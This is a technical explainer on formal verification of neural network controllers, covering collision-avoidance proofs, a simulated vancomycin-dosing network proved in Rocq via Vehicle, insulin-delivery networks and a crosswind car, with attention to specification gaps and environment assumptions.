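An aircraft encounter ends after a few minutes, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the journey lasts. Proving this requires an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every permitted starting state and no collisions. A system in the set must also stay in it through each decision and the movement that follows. By induction, such a system never collides. The vancomycin proof uses the same kind of induction over doses.

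Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method called VerSAILLE that uses invariants to verify neural controllers. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving statements about programs that interact with physical processes. The user first writes a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and proves a statement of this form:

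initial conditions → [(envelope; physics)<sup>*</sup>] no collision

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the statement after them is true at the end of every possible run. The proof therefore covers every controller that stays within the envelope, for any length of time.

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision per second. Its braking distance from a closing speed v is v²/10 metres, so a natural invariant is that the gap always exceeds this distance. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, after one second the gap is 19 metres, the closing speed is 12 metres per second and the braking distance is 14.4 metres, so the action is within the envelope. If it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, the gap is 18 metres and the braking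 distance is 19.6 metres, so the action is outside the envelope.

VerSAILLE derives the network property from the envelope. The network must choose a permitted action in every state inside the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a solver correctly verifies this property, the proof about the envelope also applies to the network. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested had no such connection to a proof about collisions.

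Most solvers accept only linear constraints, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, encloses such curves between straight lines and divides the problem into pieces that an existing solver can handle. Because the enclosure can produce false alarms, N³V checks each suspected violation against the exact curve. This is feasible because the network reduces to a single linear formula in the region around the suspected violation.

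They applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance. They proved the networks safe for an unlimited time in some scenarios and found unsafe behaviour in others, for which N³V listed every region of states where it occurs. As with Bak and Tran's work, the result depends on the equations for how the aircraft move. It also holds only within the chosen range of inputs. A violation may not end in a collision, because an envelope may forbid some safe actions.

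Engineers can use a complete list of unsafe regions to retrain a network. In a cruise-control example, Teuber and colleagues found that a network with 256 ReLUs chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and that some of these led to crashes. They retrained it with extra practice in those regions. After two rounds, N³V proved it safe for unlimited time except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. For comparison, they gave four reachability tools from the 2022 competition a problem with only 0.009% of the states. One tool proved safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three proved nothing.

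## A drug-dosing network with a proof that it never overdoses

Teuber and colleagues proved one half of their result with a solver and the other half in a theorem prover for physical systems, then joined the two by hand. Daggitt and colleagues join the two halves of their own proof inside Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant. Their example is a simulated device that doses vancomycin with the same kind of 192-neuron network that Sirman and colleagues describe. They prove that the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. But a network that never gives the drug also satisfies the specification. The concentration could also reach almost twice the limit in a patient who clears the drug ten times more slowly than the model assumes.

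### The model of the patient

The proof covers these ranges of the network's five inputs:

- drug concentration from 0 to 30
- temperature from 36.5 to 40
- white blood cell count from 7.5 to 20
- age from 18 to 89
- weight from 50 to 100

Daggitt and colleagues give no units. They built the network to show that the specification can be satisfied, and they do not present it as ready for patients.

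The one-compartment model treats the body as a single volume V, which absorbs the drug at a rate k<sub>a</sub> and clears it at a rate k<sub>e</sub>. If the patient receives a dose D at time 0, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D × k<sub>a</sub> / (V(k<sub>a</sub> − k<sub>e</sub>)) × (exp(−k<sub>e</sub>t) − exp(−k<sub>a</sub>t))

where exp(x) is e to the power x. The concentration starts at zero, rises while absorption is faster than elimination, and then falls. It peaks at time t* = ln(k<sub>a</sub>/k<sub>e</sub>) / (k<sub>a</sub> − k<sub>e</sub>). Substituting t* into the formula gives a peak of (D/V) × exp(−k<sub>e</sub>t*).

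The paper's appendix sets k<sub>a</sub> = 4.5, k<sub>e</sub> = 3.5, V = 10 and the safe limit at 30. The peak then comes at t* = 0.25, and each unit of dose adds 0.0415 to it. A patient with no drug in the blood can therefore receive about 723 units before the peak reaches 30. (Daggitt and colleagues give the constants, but this dose and the other doses and levels calculated from them here are not in their paper.)

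### From one dose to any number of doses

The network property requires that for every input in the ranges above,

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ limit

The theorem states that if the network has this property, the total concentration stays between 0 and the limit at all times, after any number of doses. The total is the sum of what each dose contributes. The proof is by induction. Suppose the total stays under the limit for the first n doses, and the device then gives another:

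1. Until the new dose, the total is under the limit by assumption.
2. After the new dose, the earlier doses contribute less and less. The proof requires the time between doses to be at least t*, so they have all passed their peaks. Their total never again exceeds its value at the moment of the new dose, which is the network's first input.
3. The new dose never contributes more than its peak.
4. The network property says that these two amounts add up to at most the limit.

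The appendix sets the time between doses to 2. By then, the drug level from a first dose of 723 has fallen from its peak of 30 to about 0.26, so the second dose can be at most about 717.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses around 200 items from existing libraries. Much of it spells out calculus that a person would do without comment. For example, the formula gives a negative concentration for times before the dose, so the proof uses max(0, C). To differentiate this function away from its corner, Daggitt and colleagues had to prove a general rule about the derivative of a maximum, which is now part of Rocq's analysis library.

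### One specification for three tools

A developer needs a machine learning library to train such a network, a solver to verify it and a proof assistant for the induction. Each tool has its own input format. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually write the same property three times and judge informally that the three versions agree.

Vehicle is a language for writing the property once. The vancomycin specification declares a network with five numbers in and one out, parameters such as k<sub>a</sub> and k<sub>e</sub>, and the properties the network must have. Vehicle translates this file into three forms:

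- **A penalty for training.** This is a number that measures how badly the network breaks the property. Training reduces it but doesn't guarantee that the property holds everywhere.
- **Queries for Marabou.** Each one asks for an input that breaks the property. If Marabou finds one, Vehicle converts it back into the units of the specification.
- **Code for the proof assistant.** This contains the network's type and its verified properties, ready for use in the second proof.

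Converting units matters because many networks receive rescaled inputs. In a car example from the same group, a limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 in the solver's query. A car expert can check the limit in metres but would have trouble recognising the rescaled value.

Even with Vehicle, the Marabou solver accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot handle the exponentials in the dosing formula. For a patient with known rates, however, the exponentials at the peak are fixed numbers, so the developer can supply rounded bounds for them. The appendix uses 0.4149 and 0.4150 for one exponential, and 0.3227 and 0.3228 for the other. Vehicle combines these bounds to overestimate the peak, and the Rocq proof confirms that the true values lie between them. The overestimate lowers the largest first dose only from about 723 to 722.

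The first version, *Vehicle* (2022), connected Marabou to one proof assistant, Agda. Vehicle can now export to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and each exporter took fewer than 1,000 lines of code. The choice of proof assistant mattered for the vancomycin proof because Agda's standard library has no standard definition of the real numbers, whereas Rocq already had libraries for derivatives and for bounding exponentials.

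### What Rocq takes on trust

In the file that Vehicle exports to Rocq, the network is a function with a name and a type but no definition, and its properties are axioms.

If Marabou made a mistake and the real network sometimes overdoses, Rocq would still accept the whole proof, because it has no other information about the network that could contradict the axiom. Many other functions do have the property, and the theorem would be true of them but not of the network in the device.

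Vehicle adds a lot of code to the trusted base. The code that links it to training tools and solvers runs to about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, compared with five pages of C for Necula and Lee's checker. Not all of it is critical, because a training error only produces a worse network, which the solver should then reject. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the solver are correct. They did not prove this for the translation for proof assistants, but Daggitt and colleagues have since added a written argument for much of it, assuming that Vehicle's type checker works correctly. They acknowledge the larger trusted base and argue that the risk of a mismatch is low because the language is so small.

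The printed example shows what a mismatch could look like. The command that runs the solver sets k<sub>a</sub> to 3.5 and k<sub>e</sub> to 4.5, but the exported Rocq file swaps them. This is probably a slip in the text, since Vehicle saves the parameter values along with the solver's answer. If the solver had really used the values in the command, it would have allowed a first dose of up to 930, which would peak at about 39 in a patient with the exported rates. In the 1996 scheme, the consumer would catch such an error by independently deriving the statement.

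Daggitt and colleagues propose replacing the axioms with imported proofs, since Marabou can produce them and the Imandra checker can verify them. Isabelle/HOL might suit this well because Vehicle exports the network property there as an assumption about an unspecified network, and a user could later supply the actual network and a checked proof.

The proof assistant would then have to represent the network itself, which has been difficult so far. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons or a few thousand weights. The vancomycin network is close to that size.

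### A network that never treats anyone

The specification sets an upper limit on the dose, but its only lower limit is zero. A network whose weights are all zero would always recommend a dose of 0. For that network, the network property requires only that the current concentration is at most 30, which the input range already guarantees. The solver would verify the property, the induction would succeed, and Rocq would accept a proof of safety for a device that never treats an infection.

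The specification in the appendix differs slightly because Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt it to Marabou's limited handling of strict inequalities. It requires the dose to be greater than 0, and less than 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. A network that always recommends 0.0005 would pass, although it would help patients no more than one that always recommends 0, which would fail.

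The adapted version also conflicts with the original property when the concentration is exactly 30, because any positive dose then takes the concentration over the limit, by up to 0.00004. The excess is medically insignificant, but the axioms as printed do not quite imply the property that the induction needs.

Daggitt and colleagues assume that the trained network already gives the best dose, and use the proof only to rule out dangerous ones. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues recommend this approach in general, proving the safety-critical properties and letting the network optimise everything else. It makes sense for a car, which can arrive late and still be safe if it stays on the road, but works less well for an antibiotic, because too little of the drug is also dangerous. Low vancomycin concentrations may lead to treatment failure, according to *Dose Tailoring of Vancomycin Through Population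 Pharmacokinetic Modeling Among Surgical Patients*.

A lower limit would need a measure of how much drug is enough. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the official US label for a vancomycin injection (revised in June 2026), includes a possible measure. In animal studies, the drug's effect tracks the area under the concentration curve divided by the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. In the one-compartment model, a dose D adds D/(V × k<sub>e</sub>) to that area. A minimum area is therefore a linear constraint on the dose, which Marabou could check.

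The medical side is harder because the network has no input that describes the bacteria and, according to the label, clinical trials have not established which measure best predicts a cure. The worst case for an upper limit is a patient who clears the drug slowly, but for a lower limit it is one who clears it quickly. Some critically ill patients clear it quickly, according to *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients*, and they risk getting too little.

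The two limits could also contradict each other. For patients with impaired kidneys, the label recommends a first dose of at least 15 milligrams per kilogram, which is a minimum of 750 to 1,500 milligrams for the weights in the specification. If the paper's units are milligrams and litres, the upper limit allows only 723 milligrams, so no network could satisfy both. A developer who added the label's minimum would learn this from the solver and would have to change the model or the safe limit before training could help.

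### A patient who clears the drug slowly

The elimination rate k<sub>e</sub> is an important environment assumption. Suppose the solver has verified the network for k<sub>e</sub> = 3.5, but the patient's true rate is 0.35. The table compares the two cases, using the formula above and the appendix's other constants. These figures are also not from the paper.

| | Assumed rate, 3.5 | True rate, 0.35 |
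|---|---|---|
| Time of peak | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Peak per unit of dose | 0.0415 | 0.0806 |
| Peak after a dose of 723 | 30 | 58 |
| Concentration when the next dose is due | 0.26 | 39 |
| Largest safe first dose | 723 | 372 |

The first dose raises the patient's concentration to almost twice the limit. When the next dose is due, the concentration is still 39. The network property covers only concentrations from 0 to 30, so the certificate does not apply to what the network does next.

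Every part of the proof is still valid. The Rocq proof works for any positive rates, as long as k<sub>a</sub> and k<sub>e</sub> differ and the doses are far enough apart. Rerunning the solver with k<sub>e</sub> = 0.35 would limit the first dose to 372. But someone has to know the patient's rate, and the network has no input for kidney function.

A more cautious property would avoid the problem by requiring the current concentration plus D/V to stay under the limit. The peak is (D/V) × exp(−k<sub>e</sub>t*), which is always less than D/V, so the proof would hold for every elimination rate, provided each dose still peaks before the next one. The first dose would be much smaller, 300 instead of 723.

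Even if the rate is correct at first, it may not stay correct. According to the label, vancomycin can injure the kidneys, and the risk increases with the drug's concentration in the blood. Injured kidneys clear the drug more slowly, which raises the concentration further. The model omits this feedback because k<sub>e</sub> is constant. The drug can also lower the white blood cell count, sometimes after a week or more of treatment, which could take the count below the range the proof covers.

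The proof also assumes that the device measures the drug concentration exactly. If a sensor reads 20 when the true level is 25, the network may give a dose that adds 10 and takes the patient to 35. The paper's crosswind car example does allow for sensor error. The theorem as printed also leaves out any drug from earlier treatment. The network receives the starting concentration as an input, but the total includes only the doses the device gives.

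### Comparison with real vancomycin

A tenfold error in the elimination rate is well within the variation among real patients. According to the FDA label, the half-life of vancomycin (the time its concentration takes to fall by half) is 4 to 6 hours in patients with normal kidneys and averages 7.5 days in patients without working kidneys, which is 30 to 45 times as long.

Milder kidney impairment matters too. *Vancomycin Dosing in Neutropenic Patients* calculates the elimination rate per hour as 0.0143 plus 0.00327 times the creatinine clearance, a standard measure of kidney function, in millilitres per minute. The rate is 0.34 per hour at a healthy clearance of 100, but 0.047 at a clearance of 10. In simulations of children in *How Much Vancomycin Dose Is Enough For The MRSA Infection*, the same daily dose left an average of 6.6 milligrams per litre in the blood before the next dose if the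 kidneys were healthy, and 17.3 if they were moderately impaired.

The other constants are harder to compare because the paper gives no units. The published values below come from the label.

| | Model | Published |
|---|---|---|
| How the drug enters the blood | Gradual absorption at rate 4.5 | Infusion into a vein over at least an hour |
| Half-life, normal kidneys | 0.2 (12 minutes if time is in hours, 4.75 hours if in days) | 4 to 6 hours |
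| Time between doses | 2 | 6 or 12 hours |
| Volume for a patient of 50 to 100 kg | 10 | 15 to 43 litres |

No unit of time fits every row. If time is in days, the half-life is realistic but the patient gets a dose only every two days. If it is in hours, the half-life is far too short, and the "slow" rate of 0.35 in the example above is about normal for a healthy adult.

The absorption step does not match how patients with infections in the blood, bones or lungs receive vancomycin, because the label for this injection allows only infusion into a vein. Another FDA label also lists vancomycin by mouth, but for gut infections. This matters for the proof because absorption spreads out the dose and lowers the predicted peak. If time is in days, the model's peak comes about six hours after the dose. With the same volume and elimination rate, a dose of 723 infused over one hour would peak at about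 67 instead of 30.

Vancomycin also takes 30 minutes to an hour to spread between two compartments, roughly the blood and the tissues, according to *Vancomycin-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*. Until it has spread, the concentration in the blood is higher than a one-compartment model predicts. The label reports an average of about 49 milligrams per litre at the end of a half-hour infusion of 500 milligrams. If the dosing-network paper's units are milligrams and litres, its model predicts a peak of only 21 for that dose. The certificate would therefore allow a dose that takes typical patients with healthy kidneys well above 30.

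Daggitt and colleagues' method does not depend on this model. The cautious property would also hold with two compartments if V were the volume of the first compartment alone, because the concentration there only falls after an injection into the blood. *Vancomycin Dosing in Neutropenic Patients* gives that volume as 0.21 litres per kilogram. A limit of 30 milligrams per litre would then cap the first dose at 6.3 milligrams per kilogram, less than half the minimum that the label recommends.

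The limit of 30 is doubtful as a safety limit for peaks. The label reports an average of 63 milligrams per litre straight after a standard one-gram infusion, falling to 23 two hours later. A specification that forbids levels above 30, even briefly, would rule out ordinary treatment. A better specification might limit the level just before each dose, or the total exposure over a day, but proving it would require a different network property and a different induction.

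## An insulin controller shrunk to an 11-kilobyte network

Researchers have trained small networks to copy older insulin-dosing algorithms that people have already used under supervision. A proof could compare such a network with the algorithm it copies, so its specification, unlike the one for vancomycin, may not need to set a safe limit. So far, the researchers have compared the two only by testing.

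### Sensor, algorithm and pump

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take glucose out of the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump. They usually aim to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Long periods above that range damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and levels below it can lead to coma or death.

An automated insulin delivery system works in a closed loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. In most systems the user still has to announce meals. The pump can only lower glucose. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton explain in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (2020) that commercial systems cannot give glucagon, the hormone that raises it. A person who has received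 too much insulin has to eat or drink something sugary.

Many of these algorithms use model predictive control. They use a model of the patient to search for the insulin schedule that brings predicted glucose closest to a target, deliver the first dose of that schedule, and search again after the next reading. The search takes a lot of computation for the small processor in a pump. A trained network avoids it by calculating a dose directly from recent readings.

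### Two small trials

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia built the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, a network that reproduces the university's model-predictive algorithm. They trained it on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original algorithm's operation, according to a review of seven randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026). The network calculates a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original. The consent form given to the trial's participants, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), stated that the network had run only in computer simulations, while 49 people had used the original during supervised hotel stays.

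Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested a smaller network as part of AIDANET, an insulin delivery system that can work without meal announcements. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. If each weight takes four bytes, the smaller network has about 2,750 weights, less than a third as many as the vancomycin network.

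In both trials, each participant used both systems in random order.

| | Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 adults | 6 adults |
| Time on each system | 20 hours in a hotel | 7 days of everyday life |
| Compared with | The original algorithm | Participants' usual commercial systems |
| Time at 70 to 180 mg/dL | 86.1% (original 87.3%) | 66.4% (usual 63.3%) |
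| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% (original 1.8%) | 1.6% (usual 0.9%) |
| Mean glucose, mg/dL | 130 (original 132) | 161 (usual 168) |

The hotel trial had too few participants to show formally that the network is no worse than the original. The AIDANET trial did not compare glucose control under the network and under the algorithm it copies. Time below 70 mg/dL was higher with AIDANET, but with only six people this could easily be chance, and Pryor and colleagues call for larger trials.

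The researchers also compared the doses themselves by giving the network and the original controller the same inputs. In the hotel trial, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour. For AIDANET, Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's, and that none differed from the original's when glucose was below 70.

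These are good results, but they describe only the inputs that occurred. If the controller doses every five minutes, it gives 288 doses a day, and about three of them fall in the remaining 1%. The 99% figure doesn't limit how far off those three can be. The result for glucose below 70 may also be based on little data. If the researchers used recordings from the pilot itself, 1.6% of six person-weeks is about 190 doses at that rate.

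### A claim about every input

Let N be the network, M the original algorithm and X the set of permitted inputs. A certificate would establish that

for every x in X, |N(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable difference in dose. This covers the doses in the remaining 1%, and it covers low glucose readings that no participant happened to have.

The solver needs a formal description of M as well as N. Suppose M uses a linear model of the patient and a quadratic cost, a common design. By a standard result in optimisation, its chosen dose satisfies a set of linear equations plus one condition for each limit, such as "insulin cannot be negative": either the dose is exactly at the limit or a multiplier attached to that limit is zero. A ReLU also has two cases, so a solver that splits cases could in principle search N and M together for an input where they disagree. The result would apply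 to the exact optimum, though, which the original software only approximates.

For AIDANET, the comparison may instead be between two networks. Rodrigues and colleagues describe its network as a replacement for a model-predictive algorithm, but the 3,500-kilobyte predecessor was probably a network too. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, describes the system under test as "a new smaller network version". Comparing two networks is conceptually simpler, because both fit the solver's format if they use ReLUs. But at four bytes per weight, the larger one would have about 875,000 weights, about 66 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

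Choosing X is also difficult. A controller's inputs usually include a history of glucose readings and insulin doses. If X allows every combination, the solver may find a disagreement only for a history in which glucose jumps from 40 to 400 in five minutes. Limiting the change between readings would exclude such histories, but a faulty sensor can produce them, and the certificate would not cover them.

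Even a small ε can add up. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the network gives 0.0317 units too much every five minutes. One dose lowers glucose by an extra 1.6 mg/dL, which is harmless. Over four hours the excess reaches about 1.5 units, enough to lower glucose by 76 mg/dL. The controller would reduce later doses as glucose fell, but it cannot remove insulin already given. A claim about single doses therefore needs a second proof about the closed loop, as it did for the collision advisories. A better claim might be one-sided, N(x) ≤ M(x) + ε, with a smaller ε when glucose is low.

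The claim also doesn't establish that M is a good controller. If M always stays at least ε below the maximum safe dose, N is safe as well. But if M gives 3 units where 1 is safe, a network that passes with ε = 0.05 must give at least 2.95. Equivalence is therefore most useful when the original has a long record in patients, because some of that evidence then applies to the network too. In this case, the record covered 49 people staying in hotels.

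Kovatchev has plans that would end the network's equivalence to the original controller. In the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), he says a network version can learn from the wearer's data. Because this learning would deliberately make the network differ from the original, the manufacturer would have to prove equivalence again after each update, probably with a larger ε, or find another specification.

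### Networks that predict more insulin will raise glucose

Kushner and colleagues tested a property that does not depend on an older controller. They studied networks that predict future glucose, which a model-predictive controller can use as its model of the patient. With everything else equal, more insulin should lower the prediction. If G is the glucose history and u and u′ are two insulin histories, with u′ at least as large as u at every time, the property is

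N(G, u′) ≤ N(G, u)

A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the test has to cover two runs of the same network. Kushner and colleagues calculated how much a prediction could change as insulin increased, both within the range of the training data and outside it. They trained several two-layer networks on data from an earlier trial in which people used an insulin system at home.

Networks trained in the standard way predicted glucose accurately but violated the property. Kushner and colleagues say the likely cause is that people take a large dose of insulin just before eating. The meal raises glucose, and the insulin takes one or two hours to bring it down. Meal records are often missing or unreliable, so the network receives the insulin as an input but not the food, and it learns to attribute the rise to the insulin.

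Suppose, for example, that half the training records contain a dose of 5 units followed by a 60 mg/dL rise in glucose, and the other half contain no insulin and no change. The best linear fit is that each unit raises glucose by 12 mg/dL. A controller using this model to bring a patient from 60 up to 110 mg/dL would give about 4 units of insulin, which could kill the patient.

More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the model already fits the records perfectly. The property comes from physiology rather than from the data. Kushner and colleagues developed a training method that produces networks with the property and loses little accuracy. The property also makes an attractive specification because it holds for every patient, whereas the vancomycin property depended on each patient's elimination rate.

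This property is weak, however, because a network that predicts a fall of only 0.1 mg/dL per unit satisfies it. A controller using that prediction would give an enormous dose to bring down high glucose. To rule this out, the specification must set a minimum effect, for example that each extra unit lowers the prediction by at least k. The right k differs between people and over time, so the specification again depends on the patient.

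### Small networks inside a controller

Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan put networks of this kind into a closed loop in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*. Each network predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from three hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. Networks with 16 neurons in two hidden layers had an average error of about 7 mg/dL, roughly the same as the sensor's error.

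The controller uses three networks. One predicts mean glucose, and the other two predict an upper and a lower level that glucose should cross only rarely, for example 5% of the time. The controller searches for a series of doses that keeps the lower prediction above 70 and the upper one below 210, with the predicted mean as close as possible to a target of 140. For this search, it encodes the ReLUs much as a verification solver does when looking for a proof.

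When no series of doses meets all the limits, the controller drops the limit on high glucose, then the limit on the mean. If there is still no solution, it gives the patient's usual background dose or stops the insulin.

The data came from 17 patients over 40 nights each and from six virtual patients in a standard simulator. Dutta and colleagues discarded the first three hours of each night because the evening meal's size and insulin dose were unknown. This removes some of the misleading records that Kushner and colleagues describe, but the training data for these patients' networks include no daytime meals.

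Dutta and colleagues tested the controller in 2,580 simulated runs but proved nothing about the closed loop. Glucose fell too low in about 2% of runs. In the tests based on real patients' data, a second network trained on the same records simulated the patient, so the controller and its test could share mistakes. The upper and lower predictions are statistical estimates, so glucose will sometimes fall outside them even if the networks are perfect. A proof would need hard bounds on how far the patient's glucose can differ from the prediction.

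In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) formally analyzed a simpler closed-loop controller, which switches between preset insulin rates as glucose moves from one range to another. They checked it against the Dalla-Man model, which the simulator also uses. That model has ten changing quantities and more than 40 parameters for each patient, some of which may vary over time. Replacing the switching rules with a network would add all the network's ReLU cases to an already difficult problem.

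### What the controller cannot observe

The poster *Synergy In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* lists meals, physical activity, sensor errors, network delays and changes in the patient's body as sources of risk. A closed-loop proof needs an environment assumption for each.

Delays matter a lot at meals. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) built a network that detects meals the user has not announced. Food takes time to digest, and glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, so on average a sensor could detect a rise only 20 minutes after a meal. The network took 25.9 minutes and detected 20 of 24 meals. One of the four missed meals was high in fat, which slows the rise in glucose.

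The network also falsely detected four meals. In one case, the participant had eaten sugar to treat low glucose, and the network classified the resulting sharp rise as a meal. Extra insulin then is dangerous, though this participant was not harmed. Participants were also asked to confirm each dose before the pump delivered it. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues plan to switch off meal detection after a user reports eating sugar as a treatment, which adds the assumption that users will report it.

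Exercise can lower glucose without any change in insulin, so a controller that receives only glucose and insulin data detects the effect late. One trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues tested a new controller that also received heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch. Participants using it spent 1.3% of a 12-hour clinic session with low glucose, compared with 2.5% for another exercise-aware system, but the difference could have been due to chance.

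When the tubing is blocked, the pump logs a dose that never reaches the body. The controller uses this log as its insulin history, so it may withhold insulin as if the missing dose were about to take effect. A proof that the network handles every insulin history correctly would still be valid, because it doesn't cover whether the history matches what the patient received.

Insulin sensitivity, or how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose, also changes. *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (de Farias and Bessa, 2022) presents a network that keeps learning as it doses, with a stability proof that glucose eventually stays within ε/λ of the target. The designer chooses the constant λ, and ε is the network's largest error in estimating everything the controller's equation leaves out, including meals and changes in the body.

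The proof does not specify the size of ε. The network's only input is the gap between current glucose and the target, so with fixed weights it gives the same estimate for a small meal and a large one at the same glucose level. Its worst error is therefore at least half the difference between the two meals' effects. In simulations, virtual patients' glucose was in range more than 95% of the time, but the patients' parameters varied by only 10% over the day.

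A sensor fault can make a correct rule harmful. In late 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, and the FDA published an alert. Suppose such a sensor reads 65 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is 250, and the controller has a certificate that it gives no insulin when the reading is below 70. The controller stops the insulin, and the patient's glucose keeps rising. A proof could cover ordinary sensor error by assuming that readings are within 20 mg/dL of the true value, but it would not cover this fault, because the controller receives the same input whether a reading of 65 is true or false.

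## Two cars whose safety rests on assumptions about wind and sensors

The insulin example suggested that a proof could allow for ordinary sensor error by setting a limit on it. The proof for a simulated car driving in a crosswind sets such a limit, and another on the wind. Anyone can calculate how far off the road the car might go if either limit is wrong. The proofs for a small racing car that steers by laser set no such limits. Researchers verified seven of its controllers, but the car then crashed with one of them in all ten test runs in an ordinary hallway.

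### The car in the crosswind

The problem comes from *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990). A vehicle follows a straight course in a crosswind. Positions and speeds are whole numbers, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. The control program uses only which side of the course the vehicle is on now and which side it was on one step earlier. Boyer, Green and Moore proved by machine that the vehicle never gets more than three units off course, and that it returns to the course if the wind stays steady for at least four steps.

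A tutorial by Imandra, which makes the proof assistant of the same name, proves the first result with an invariant of 13 "good" combinations of position and sideways drift. When the tutorial substitutes a faulty controller, the software finds a counterexample in which the wind rises three times in a row.

Daggitt and colleagues replaced the control program with a neural network and gave the car a sensor that measures its position with some error. They proved that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The road is 6 wide, so the car must stay within 3 of the centre line. *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial for Vehicle, the specification language used in the vancomycin proof, gives the distances in metres and the wind in metres per second.

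At each step, four quantities change in this order:

- the wind w becomes w + d, where d is the shift
- the position p becomes p + v + w, where v is the car's own sideways velocity
- the sensor gives a reading s = p + e, where e is its error
- the velocity v becomes v + u, where u is the network's output

The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′. The solver has to prove that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre line,

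|u + 2s − s′| < 1.25

Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem in four proof assistants, again assuming that the network property holds. They point out that reachability tools would not help to prove the theorem because it has no time limit.

### Where the limit of 3 comes from

Let p′ be the previous position and e′ the previous sensor error. The proof finds the next position as follows:

1. In the last step the car moved from p′ to p. If nothing changed, it would move by p − p′ again.
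2. The network changes the velocity by u and the wind shifts by d, so the next position is 2p − p′ + u + d.
3. By the network property, u = s′ − 2s + r, where r is between −1.25 and 1.25.
4. Since s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′, the next position is 2p − p′ + (p′ + e′) − 2(p + e) + r + d, which simplifies to e′ − 2e + r + d.

The position, velocity and wind speed have all cancelled. What remains is three sensor errors, the wind shift and the network's own deviation, so

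|next position| < 3 × (largest sensor error) + (largest wind shift) + 1.25

With the assumed values, this is 0.75 + 1 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is then within 3.25 of the centre line, so the network property applies again and the argument repeats. If the car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity, its first position is at most 1 from the centre, so the induction has a valid starting point.

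If the sensor's error can reach 0.5, the formula gives 3.75, which is 0.75 off the road. If the sensor is as good as assumed but the wind can shift by 1.5, the formula gives 3.5, which is also off the road. A checker would accept the network's certificate in both cases because the certificate covers only readings and outputs, but it would no longer guarantee that this car stays on the road.

The table shows one way this can happen if the network's output is always s′ − 2s + 1.2, which the property permits. The car has drifted from 0 to 1, and the wind is about to push it outwards by another 1.

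| | Sensor errors of 0.25 | Sensor errors of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous position | 0, measured as 0.25 | 0, measured as 0.5 |
| Current position | 1, measured as 0.75 | 1, measured as 0.5 |
| Network's output | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| Next position | 2.95 | 3.7 |

With the worse sensor, the two readings are identical, so the car appears still while it is drifting towards the edge. A trained network might deviate less than 1.2 and stay on the road, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

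The figures of 3.75 and 3.5 also apply only while both readings stay within 3.25. A car at 3.7 may well produce a larger reading. The certificate doesn't limit the network's output for such a reading, so it no longer limits where the car could end up.

A manufacturer could restore the guarantee by training a more accurate network. The road's half-width of 3 has to cover the effects of sensor error, wind and network error, which take up 0.75, 1 and 1.25 respectively. A sensor error of 0.5 leaves only 0.5 for the network. At a sensor error of two-thirds, nothing is left, and a proof of this form is impossible however accurate the network is.

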